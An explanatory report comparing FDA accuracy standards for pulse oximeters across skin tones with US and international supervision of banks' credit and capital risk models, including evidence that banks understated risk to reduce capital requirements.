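The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance issued that January, recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults. Testers would sort them into three groups using the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, with at least a quarter of the participants in each group. They would also measure skin color with an instrument. The device should then meet three criteria:

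1. The root mean square error over all participants is below 3%.
2. The largest difference in bias between any two skin-tone groups is below 3.5 points when true saturation is between 70% and 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher.
3. The same limits hold for the difference in bias across a wide range of instrument-measured skin color.

In each case, the whole 95% confidence interval has to be within the limit. The second and third criteria provide most of the protection for dark-skinned patients. If a quarter of the participants in the earlier example had dark skin, the pooled error would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%, so the device might well meet the first criterion. It would fail the second, because its 3-point difference is twice the limit above 85% saturation.

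A maker whose device meets the criteria could state on the package that it was found to "perform comparably across groups of individuals with a wide variety of skin tones". The FDA would list such devices on its website. It also asks makers of oximeters already on sale to submit new data, and generally intends to review the data within 30 days if the device has not changed significantly. Undark (2025) suggested also listing devices that nobody has thoroughly tested across skin tones. That would help buyers, who cannot otherwise tell whether a device without the statement failed testing or was never tested.

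The main dispute has been over the number of participants. The FDA had proposed 24 a year earlier, and the ISO's draft standard also specifies 24, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that commenters asked the FDA to explain the increase and to move closer to the ISO. Michael Lipnick, who co-wrote the 34-device study, and colleagues set out their objections in an article reprinted as Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could soon run tests of this size, which could raise prices and reduce the choice of devices. They would let makers justify a smaller sample, since a very accurate oximeter needs fewer participants to prove its accuracy.

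They also found ways to meet the criteria without serving the purpose. Only half of the darkest group needs to have dark skin by the instrument's measure, so a test could meet the criteria with just 12.5% of all participants having dark skin by that measure. Testers may also warm volunteers' hands, which strengthens the pulse signal and, according to some evidence, could mask differences between skin tones. The draft does not prohibit warming, but it calls for makers to report the range of signal strength in the test, so an expert reader could suspect a favorable setup.

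All of this is still a proposal. The document was on the FDA's "under construction" list for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it is in the second tier, which, as Taylor explains, means the agency will publish it if resources permit. Some companies already use the draft as a benchmark. Medtronic said in 2026 that its newly cleared oximeter did better than the draft requires across all skin tones. Philips reported an error of 1.6% for a new sensor, with a difference of less than half a percentage point between light and dark skin, but said its work had begun before the draft appeared.

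### A better number or a published range

The draft's limits on bias would correct the averaging problem, but they may still allow too much bias. Martin and colleagues tested five of the English home oximeters on 903 patients in intensive care. Depending on the model, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in darker skin than in lighter skin, which is around or below the FDA's proposed limit for higher saturations. Yet when the blood test showed 92% or less, the device read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases in patients with darker skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% in patients with lighter skin. For each model, the rate was between 2.3 and 7.1 times as high in darker skin. False alarms were more common in lighter skin. These patients were on ventilators, so the rates may differ for people at home, but the pattern matches the first table, where a small bias near a cut-off causes many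 additional misses. Martin and colleagues conclude that neither bias nor root mean square error adequately reflected the differences in diagnosis.

It would therefore be better to set a maximum rate of missed low oxygen for each skin-tone group, at the cut-offs people use in practice. This rate would be hard to measure in patients. Martin and colleagues needed 24 hospitals and more than two years to collect 891 blood results at or below 92%. Lipnick and colleagues note that patients with low but stable oxygen are rare in well-equipped hospitals, and suggest making laboratory tests more like clinical conditions instead.

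Disclosure would give users a range. In the earlier example, a reading of 94% would mean a true saturation of roughly 90% to 98% for a light-skinned patient and 87% to 95% for a dark-skinned one (ignoring how common each level is among patients). A nurse who saw those ranges on the screen would have good reason to order a blood test for the dark-skinned patient. The FDA's draft recommends some of this disclosure. Labels for prescription devices would give the bias in each of the three skin-tone groups, with confidence intervals. Labels for oximeters sold directly to consumers would explain the range of true values behind a reading but wouldn't need separate figures by skin tone, so home users, who can't check a reading with a blood test, would get less useful information.

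Even good error figures help only if the person reading the device sees and understands them. Lipnick and colleagues think clinicians are unlikely to read package inserts or to know what a root mean square error is. They prefer plain-language summaries or a display that shows uncertainty as it changes. At the FDA's 2024 meeting, the mother of a girl who had used an oximeter for ten years said that even the existing warning icons were hard to understand without medical training.

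A limit on missed low oxygen protects home users better than a disclosed range, because it works even if they never read the leaflet. Hospitals that buy oximeters in bulk could use published figures for each skin tone to choose among devices that meet the limit. In its draft guidance for AI devices, the FDA also asks for subgroup results but sets no limits on the gaps between subgroups. Setting a limit and publishing figures both require the same data, from enough dark-skinned participants in a test that the maker cannot skew. Independent testing has begun on a small scale. APSF's *The Open Oximetry Project* describes a program that has published results for 20 devices. Some read high in dark skin, some read low, and some showed no apparent bias.

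## American guidance on banks' credit models

American banks have relied on statistical models for decades to estimate which borrowers will repay. Three federal agencies supervise these banks. The Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and some state banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many other state banks. The agencies publish guidance on how a bank should check its own models, and their examiners assess how well it does so. None of the three has set an accuracy threshold for credit models, and none reviews each model before a bank may use it, as the FDA does with oximeters.

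### How a credit score is made

The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examiners' manual that dates from March 2007, describes the usual steps in building a credit scoring model. A modeler collects past accounts and labels each one good or bad. For ordinary borrowers, "bad" usually means a payment at least 90 days late, a debt the bank has written off, or a damaging public record. A typical sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeler looks for characteristics that differ between good and bad accounts, such as existing debt or time with the same employer, and narrows the candidates, which may number in the hundreds, to a short list. An applicant earns points for each characteristic on that list, and the total is the score.

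Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so modelers use assumptions to classify them as good or bad, a procedure known as reject inference. Lending to them would show whether they repay, but the FDIC considers that too expensive a way to improve a model.

The best-known scores come from the company FICO. The classic version runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt within two years. To turn a score into a probability, a bank needs an odds chart, which shows how often borrowers with each score have defaulted. The FDIC normally expects a bank with enough history to draw up its own chart. The bank then chooses a cut-off and lends to applicants who score at or above it. Some banks choose a band of scores instead and send the applicants inside it to a loan officer.

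### Why there is no required error rate

The right cut-off depends on what each kind of error costs. If a good account earns a bank $50 and a bad one costs it $2,000, the bank should lend only where it expects at least 40 good accounts for each bad one. A lender that charges more interest can accept worse odds. A single maximum default rate would push the two lenders toward the same customers. The FDIC lets each bank choose its cut-off according to its appetite for risk.

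Accuracy is also a poor measure when nearly everyone repays. With 60 good accounts for each bad one, a model that approved every applicant would be right 98.4% of the time. A bank could exceed that by lending only to its safest applicants, because the people it refuses aren't counted. The pneumonia tool passed its threshold in a similar way, by declining difficult cases. But a doctor can examine a patient the tool has declined, while a refused borrower may go without the loan, and then nobody finds out whether the refusal was a mistake.

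Bank supervisors are also mainly concerned with keeping banks solvent. A bank loses its own money when its model approves the wrong people, so it has a reason to fix the model. An oximeter maker lacks that incentive because a missed diagnosis doesn't harm it. The bank's incentive is a fair argument for letting it choose the acceptable error rate, but only for wrongful approvals. Wrongly refusing a reliable borrower costs the bank perhaps $50 and doesn't threaten its solvency.

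The closest thing to an official reason for not setting a number is a later OCC policy, now in the Code of Federal Regulations. The OCC intends to limit "numerical thresholds" in its guidance and to treat any that remain as examples. This explains why the guidance lacks numbers, but not why the agencies never wrote a binding regulation with one, as they have for the models behind capital requirements.

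### The OCC's 1997 guidance

When the OCC issued its first detailed guidance on credit scoring models, the comptroller, Eugene Ludwig, said they "can be used well or badly", according to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*. Examiners had recently seen a good deal of misuse, and the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) lists the problems: staff weren't trained to monitor the models, banks applied models to products or regions they weren't built for, and employees overrode the scores too often.

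The OCC told banks to compare a model's results with its forecasts from the start, because a bank that doesn't know how a model performed when new can't measure how much its performance has declined. Reports on applicants would be available almost at once and would show whether current applicants still resembled the people in the original sample. Reports on repayment would take longer, since a borrower's quality normally doesn't show for 18 to 24 months.

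The OCC illustrated how a credit model can deteriorate with three lines relating scores to the odds of repayment. On the first, from the original sample, there were 60 good accounts for each bad one at a score of 200. On the second there were only 30, but the odds still improved with score at the same rate. Developers often call such a model valid because it still ranks people correctly, though twice as many of them may default. The third line was both lower and flatter, so the model had also become worse at telling borrowers apart. The OCC did not say how far a line could fall before a bank had to replace the model, which depended on the bank's tolerance for risk and the price of a new model.

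A forecast could also fail even when each group of borrowers defaulted at about the predicted rate. Banks would mail offers to people within a range of scores, and riskier people accepted far more often than safer ones, so losses on the whole campaign were much higher than planned.

The OCC was stricter about overrides, in which an employee refuses someone above the cut-off or approves someone below it. It wanted each bank to set a maximum override rate and record the reasons for overrides. Some banks with a cut-off band, say from 190 to 210, excluded everyone inside the band from their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended calculating overrides with 210 as the cut-off, so that approvals inside the band would count.

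A large part of the bulletin's appendix dealt with discrimination. Banks could not score applicants by race, sex or religion, and a model that scored age could not treat applicants 62 or older less favorably because of their age. Examiners would compare overrides across groups to see whether employees made exceptions for some applicants and not others. The OCC would still accept a neutral-looking variable that hurt a protected group if the variable had a statistical link to repayment and an understandable connection to creditworthiness.

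### The 2011 guidance

*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, extended this approach from credit scores to every kind of quantitative model. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it together, and the FDIC adopted the text in 2017 as its own *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, generally exempting banks with under $1 billion in assets. In these documents, "model risk" means the harm from decisions based on a faulty model, or on a sound one that people misuse.

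In the first stage, development, the developers write down what the model is for, explain the theory behind it and show that the data suit the bank's own customers. They test it under ordinary and extreme conditions to find out where it stops working.

People who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval then do most of the validation. Before the bank first uses the model, they assess its conceptual soundness by reviewing the developers' choices and evidence, and they may change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply. If they find serious faults, the bank should either not use the model or use it only under tight restrictions.

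Validation continues after a bank starts using a model. In ongoing monitoring, staff check the data and code, study overrides and compare the model's output with outside benchmarks, such as credit bureau data. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers did. One form, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The bank decides beforehand how much error it will accept, and if results keep falling outside that range, it should adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies wanted every model reviewed at least once a year, and they considered validation especially useful in good economic times, when loss forecasts tend to become too optimistic.

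Throughout the guidance, the agencies call for "effective challenge", their term for criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Such people need a reason to speak up, the skill to find faults, and enough standing in the bank to make others act on them. The agencies did not think a model's users could fill this role alone, because users seldom dispute a result that favors them. For example, a credit card division that earns bonuses for growth has little reason to complain that its scorecard approves too many people.

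The Federal Reserve's cover letter also states that "all models have some degree of uncertainty and inaccuracy", because they simplify the world, and that a bank should show that it understands and accounts for this. According to the FDIC's version of the full text, a bank can sometimes express the uncertainty as a confidence interval, or report a range of outputs instead of a single number. At other times it can only describe the uncertainty in words. It can then shift the model's output in the pessimistic direction, rely on the model less, or use it only alongside another model. The FDA's guidance on AI devices is mostly about telling users how uncertain a result is, whereas the bank agencies also wanted the uncertainty to affect the decision.

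The agencies were wary of such pessimistic adjustments, which they called conservatism. A bank that plans for the worst outcome on a curve gains little if the curve is wrong. It may also fail to improve a bad model because it believes the safety margin will cover the errors. Managers who think the numbers are always too pessimistic may start to ignore them. The agencies therefore told banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed.

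### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced this text with a shorter one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the outline of the process but changes much of the detail:

| Subject | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models; the FDIC generally left out those under $1 billion | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
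| Models | Quantitative methods of any complexity | Only "complex" ones; no simple spreadsheets or fixed rules, no generative or agentic AI |
| Acceptable error | Each bank sets its own limits | The same |
| Validation before use | Expected, with temporary exceptions | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify an exception |
| Review | At least yearly | As often as suits the model |
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and standing |
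| Uncertainty | Banks should understand it, measure it where possible and account for it | No such passage |
| Conservatism | A useful tool that banks must justify | Not mentioned |
| List of all models in use | Banks should keep one | A common industry practice |

The word "uncertainty" occurs once in the new text, in a sentence about using a model for something other than its intended purpose. The agencies still encourage banks to understand a model's "limitations" and tell users about them, and they mention adjusting the output of a model that no longer performs well. They have kept the written statement of limits, which is the form of disclosed uncertainty that takes the least effort, and dropped the request for an interval or a range.

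Under the new guidance, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it seems, because SR 11-7 was not binding either, and the footnote to that sentence cites policy statements on the role of guidance that the agencies had already adopted. The Federal Reserve's statement binds the Board itself, according to eCFR's *Use of supervisory guidance*. But examiners had a good deal of discretion in practice. Their usual tool is the "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that a bank must fix something. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, writes that the agencies' standards for issuing these notices differed and were often unpublished.

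The footnote also preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Four months later, the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) describes a joint rule, in force since November 2, under which a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from prudent standards and has caused material financial harm, is likely to cause it, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The OCC (2026) said examiners should prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. Most of SR 11-7's recommendations concerned process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has comparable standards in its own guidance, according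 to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, arguing that the limits obstruct oversight of AI risks. There is a case for the new guidance, since a bank's needs depend on its models and reviewing a trivial model every year wastes money. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

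The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 has no equivalent of the bulletin's instructions on overrides or discrimination. But the laws behind the bulletin still apply. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has its own standard for a statistically sound scoring system. A lender whose system scores age must meet that standard and periodically check that the system still predicts repayment, so part of the old guidance is still required by law.

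Ordinary machine learning models remain within the scope of SR 26-2, so its exclusion of AI mainly affects systems that write text or take actions on their own. Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) argued that banks still had to deal with the risks of these systems. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for what the agency, following an executive order, now calls "Super Intelligence". The uses it covers include credit decisions (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards and lets performance thresholds vary by use. The framework suggests monitoring both average performance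 and rare failures that could do serious harm.

### One scorecard under both texts

A hypothetical bank with $50 billion in assets introduces a credit card scorecard with a cut-off of 200. As before, the bank earns $50 on a good account and loses $2,000 on a bad one. The developers built the scorecard using accounts from a period of low unemployment.

An examiner using the 2011 text would expect the validation report to include this weakness, a range for the default forecast and an explanation of how the bank allows for the weakness. For example, the bank might plan for twice the forecast number of defaults and start with lower credit limits. Under the 2026 text, the examiner would still hope to see the weakness listed among the model's limitations, but the agencies no longer suggest a range or an allowance.

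Two years later the bank compares the forecast with the results for its first 10,000 customers, who have followed the OCC's example and defaulted about twice as often as expected:

| Score | Accounts | Bad accounts forecast | Bad accounts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–219 | 4,000 | 66 | 129 |
| 220–239 | 3,000 | 25 | 49 |
| 240 and above | 3,000 | 12 | 25 |
| All | 10,000 | 103 | 203 |

If customers default independently, chance would explain a total of about 83 to 123 defaults, so the model is badly out of calibration. Several common measures would not show this. If each approval counts as a prediction that the customer will repay, accuracy has fallen only from 99% to 98%. Bankers also use the K-S statistic, which Glennon (2006) presented at an OCC workshop. It runs from 0 for a model that does not separate good accounts from bad at all to 100 for one that separates them completely.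 Here it is 24 in both the forecast and the results, because the model ranks customers as well as before. Yet the lowest group of customers produced a loss of about $64,000 instead of the expected profit of about $65,000.

A regulator could limit the gap between forecast and actual defaults, and such a limit would have caught the problem. But defaults rise almost everywhere in a recession, so many banks would exceed the limit together and have to cut lending just when borrowers needed it. A bank could also stay within the limit by making pessimistic forecasts.

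The simplest fix is to raise the cut-off to 220, which removes the group that loses money and lifts the measured accuracy to 98.8%. But in every later group like this one, the bank would refuse 4,000 people to avoid 129 defaults, and the other 3,871 would have repaid. Neither text requires the bank to report the 3,871 figure, and those people would never learn of it.

The agencies still recommend comparing forecasts with outcomes, so an examiner at a careful bank would find much the same file in 2026 as in 2011. The change matters at a bank that set no limit on error and never compared its forecasts with outcomes. In 2011 the examiner could point to the specific steps that the bank had skipped. Now the examiner must find a violation of law or a danger to the bank's finances, and the 100 additional bad accounts cost about $205,000, which is trivial for a bank of this size. With ten million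 customers, the cost would be about $205 million and might well be material, but by then the bank would already have made the loans.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Regulators in both countries have kept more of the 2011 approach. In May 2023, the United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks should be able to show that they understand and manage their models' uncertainties, and someone independent should review the adjustments they make to a model's output. A named senior manager takes responsibility for the whole system.

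Canada's financial supervisor completed Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, whatever their size, and includes AI in its definition of a model. Each institution rates the risk of every model and uses the rating to decide how much scrutiny the model gets. Neither regulator sets a required error rate. The two countries differ from the United States mainly in how much they expect a bank to do about uncertainty and in whether their guidance covers the newest systems.

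### Evidence on results

In 2001, four years after the OCC's bulletin, an OCC official said that examiners were finding more and more fundamentally flawed scoring models in their fair-lending examinations, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Finds Growing Trend in Flawed Credit Score Models* (2001). This shows that four years of guidance had not solved the problem, but not that models had gotten worse, because banks were using more models by then and examiners may have become better at spotting faults.

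The other finding dates from about 2014, three years after SR 11-7. Experian's *Study explores how frequently lenders validate credit scores* cites a survey in which only 40% of lenders validated their models every year, though most of the larger lenders did. Experian sells validation services, so it benefits when lenders worry about validation. Some of the lenders surveyed may also have been too small for the guidance to affect them much.

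Both findings are about whether banks checked their models properly, but a bank can validate a model every year without making it any more accurate. A better test would compare forecast with actual defaults at many banks, before and after 2011. The figures needed are in the banks' internal validation reports and the agencies' examination files, which are confidential. By contrast, the FDA publishes a summary of the results for each device it clears, so outsiders could recalculate IDx-DR's sensitivity. A bank discloses its models' errors only to its own managers and its examiner, so borrowers and researchers cannot check whether anyone acted on them.

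## Bank capital models and the reporting of risk

SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 deal with models that a bank uses for its own decisions. Large banks also report some of their models' risk estimates to supervisors, and the amount of capital they must have depends on those estimates. Capital is money from shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. It absorbs losses first, so a bank with more of it can survive more bad loans. But capital costs banks more than borrowing does, so they usually prefer to borrow. Since higher risk estimates increase the capital a bank must have, it saves money by reporting low risk.

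### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The older international rules, Basel I, sorted loans into a few broad groups. Banks had to hold capital worth 8% of any corporate loan in good standing, so an unsecured loan of €1 million required €80,000 however risky the borrower was. Banks could exploit this by choosing the riskier borrowers in a group, who paid more interest but required no more capital.

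Basel II, introduced in 2007, let banks choose between a standard approach, which kept the flat charge for most corporate loans, and an internal-model approach. Under the internal-model approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. A formula in the rules turns that probability into a risk weight, and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by the weight. At a default probability of 0.38%, the weight is 65% and the bank needs about €52,000 for the €1 million loan. At 0.49%, the weight is 73% and the requirement is about €58,500. A small change in the estimated probability changes the requirement most for the safest borrowers.

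This is disclosed uncertainty about single cases, like the pneumonia tool's "80%". The rules allow a loan with a 5% chance of default but require more capital for it.

### German loans under both approaches

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared banks' risk estimates with what happened to the loans, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, the 45 that chose internal models were the largest and held about half of the loans.

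The way Germany introduced the system made a comparison possible. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years, so a single bank had loans under both approaches at once. It reported default probabilities for both, but they affected its capital only where supervisors had approved the model. These are the averages at the 45 banks:

| Year | Internal models: predicted defaults | Internal models: actual defaults | Standard approach: predicted defaults | Standard approach: actual defaults |
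|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The banks' estimates were too low every year where they set the capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point in a working paper, and the later version gives yearly gaps of 0.3 to 1.5 points. Where the estimates did not affect the requirement, the same banks were nearly right in 2008 and too pessimistic afterwards. Some pessimism is normal in a recovery, because the models are fitted to data from the bad years before it. So these banks could produce cautious estimates, and did so when caution did not raise their capital requirement.

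The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared loans to the same firm in the same year. One bank held its loan in an approved portfolio, while the other bank's portfolio was still waiting for approval. German loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all, so both banks were estimating the likelihood of the same event. The estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that were not.

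Yet the interest rates on those loans were one to two percentage points higher, as if the banks knew that the loans were riskier than they had reported. This evidence is thinner, because the register doesn't record interest rates and the researchers had to work them out from repayments and the firms' accounts. They could also make the same-firm comparison for only 1,677 yearly loan records, compared with about 50,800 for the default estimates.

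The understatement was also largest where it saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues sorted the internal-model loans into four equal groups by the probability the bank had reported:

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of those reported | Capital per €100 lent, from reported probability | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults | Missing capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
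| Up to 0.12% | Nearly 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 | €1.2 billion |

By this rough calculation the banks needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower probabilities than better-capitalized banks did for the same firm in the same year. So did banks that depended more on lending for their income.

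### Could the errors have been honest?

An unexpected recession could have led the banks to underestimate defaults unintentionally, but it would have affected their estimates for the standard loans too. Poor modeling is also an unlikely reason for the low estimates, because the approved models were slightly better at telling defaulting firms from sound ones. Good ranking did not guarantee calibration, just as the American scorecard ranked customers well but forecast only half the defaults.

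The winner's curse is a subtler possible explanation. If several banks estimate a firm's risk and the most optimistic one gets the business, the estimates attached to new loans will be too low on average even if every bank is honest. The errors did come mainly from new loans. Internal-model loans granted in the year after the reform had a shortfall about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009 than those granted in the year before, and about one point larger in 2010. Standard loans showed no such difference. Behn and colleagues can't rule out some winner's curse, but a bank that sincerely thought a firm unusually safe should have won its business by offering a lower interest rate, and the rates on these loans were higher.

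Banks might also have sought approval for their most optimistic models first, but that doesn't fit well with the errors being concentrated in new loans. Or the rules might have been too rigid, forcing banks to keep using approved models that they knew were out of date. If so, banks with more freedom should have estimated risk more accurately. Banks had more freedom under an advanced version of the approach, where they also estimated how much they would lose in a default. Their reported risk was lower and their losses were higher, though the data were too sparse for a firm conclusion.

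Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud, but they suspect that banks gave less weight to unfavorable impressions of new borrowers, a kind of judgment that auditors can't easily reconstruct. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio changed regimes, and supervisors would have noticed if they had.

Supervisors had a harder job than the researchers, partly because they did not see interest rates and examined one model at a time. Suppose a bank reports a default probability of 0.38% when the true figure is 0.49%, an error about the size of the gap between two banks' estimates for the same firm. Among 1,000 loans, the expected defaults would be 3.8 and 4.9, too close for a statistical test to separate reliably. A supervisor would need about 21,000 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, even if defaults were independent. In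 the data, the 45 banks had an average of about 1,060 internal-model loans each per year. The tenfold error among the safest borrowers would have been much easier to find.

Regulators have since reduced the banks' discretion. The Basel III reforms raise the minimum default probability that a bank may use and limit how far internal models can lower its capital requirement below the standard one. The reforms have been slow to take effect. US agencies proposed a new package of capital rules in March 2026, according to Columbia Law School's blog.

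### Fifteen banks and the same American loans

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States without using defaults. They studied syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, and compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. The data covered 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013, some of them still in a trial period before their estimates counted toward their capital requirements.

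One bank's estimates of the probability of default averaged 25% below the median, and another's 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities. The gap between low-capital and high-capital banks, averaged over whole loan portfolios, reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations. An incompetent bank should make errors in both directions, not consistently low ones. A bank with a bold attitude to risk might sincerely report low probabilities and also choose to hold little capital, but the relationship held when they compared each bank with itself over time. Low-capital banks may have picked the loans they felt most optimistic about, but this did not fully explain the relationship. It remained after controlling for how selective each bank was, and it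 also appeared among banks that had arranged the loan and so had less freedom to stay out.

The link with capital was stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less, and for riskier borrowers. Plosser and Santos explain the second pattern by the shape of the Basel curve, since a bank has to cut a high probability of default further to save the same capital. Behn and colleagues used the same curve to explain why understatement was worst among the safest borrowers. Because the curve can explain both patterns, it is weak evidence of motive in either study. The link with the banks' own capital is stronger evidence. The American comparison also can't show which banks were right, since the median itself may be too low or too high. In the published version, Plosser and Santos (2018) warn of "the perils of regulation premised on self-reporting".

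### The Basel backtest

Supervisors can check estimates faster for securities trading, because the results arrive every day. A bank that uses an internal model for its trading states its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996) set out how supervisors should compare the stated losses with the actual results. They count the days on which the bank lost more than it had stated, over 250 trading days (about a year). Up to four of these breaches put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (now called amber), and ten or more in the red zone.

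The backtest limits miscalibration, not error or risk. A bank may state an enormous loss and stay green, provided that it seldom loses more.

With a correct model and independent days, the chance of exactly *k* breaches is

> C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For zero to four breaches this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model therefore has five or more breaches about 11% of the time. (The Basel Committee publishes the same calculation, with 6.7% for exactly five.) Replacing 0.01 with other rates gives the odds for incorrect models:

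| True share of days with a breach | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (risk overstated) | 99.1% | 0.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A bank whose losses exceed its stated figure twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Starting the yellow zone at four breaches would reduce that to 26%, but would also put 24% of correct models in yellow or worse. More data would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 15 breaches would flag about 8% of correct models and miss about 10% of models with a 2% breach rate. But that test would take four years, and the bank would probably have changed its model by then. Real breaches also cluster in turbulent weeks, so these probabilities are only approximate.

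The penalties are mostly financial. Capital for trading risk is roughly the stated ten-day loss times a multiplier, which is 3 in the green zone and rises to 4 in the red. A bank that accurately states a loss of $100 million would need $300 million in capital. If its results follow a bell curve, understating the loss by about 12% doubles the breach rate to 2% and immediately cuts the requirement to $265 million. The saving disappears if the multiplier later reaches 3.4, and in the red zone the bank would need $353 million. But the penalty comes months after the saving, if it comes at all. Yellow-zone banks also have to defend their models to supervisors, and in extreme cases a red-zone bank can lose permission to use its own model.

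### How banks responded to the backtest

A bank that is short of capital has the most to gain from that delay. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested this with 497 quarterly reports from 16 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank stated losses about 20% too low. If losses follow a bell curve, that would cause breaches on about 3% of days, which the backtest would probably detect within a year.

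Honest model failure is a serious rival explanation, because the financial crisis overwhelmed banks' models and depleted their equity at the same time. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes lasting differences in skill and shocks that hit every bank. The result could still arise if the weakest banks were the least prepared for the crisis, so the researchers also looked at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank just below the boundary has good reason to be careful, while a bank that has crossed it already faces the extra scrutiny and has less to lose from another breach.

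Banks with no more than three breaches in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. The jump remained when the researchers kept only banks with two to seven past breaches (0.50 against 2.48). This isn't conclusive, because banks with more past breaches may have worse models, and the group with four or more had only 24 observations. Stronger evidence is that low equity was followed by more additional breaches at banks with four or more past breaches than at banks with fewer, although that difference was only borderline significant over the full sample.

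Banks can report lower risk without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported risk varied with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank used, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods.

Sizova (2022) concluded in *Banks' Next Top Model* that the penalties are too weak. Among 17 banks with data from 2002 to 2019, those that had understated their risk more often were less likely to report switching to a model that would raise their capital. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported 35% less risk and understated it 50% more. Sizova adds that Basel III halves the extra capital charge for breaches.

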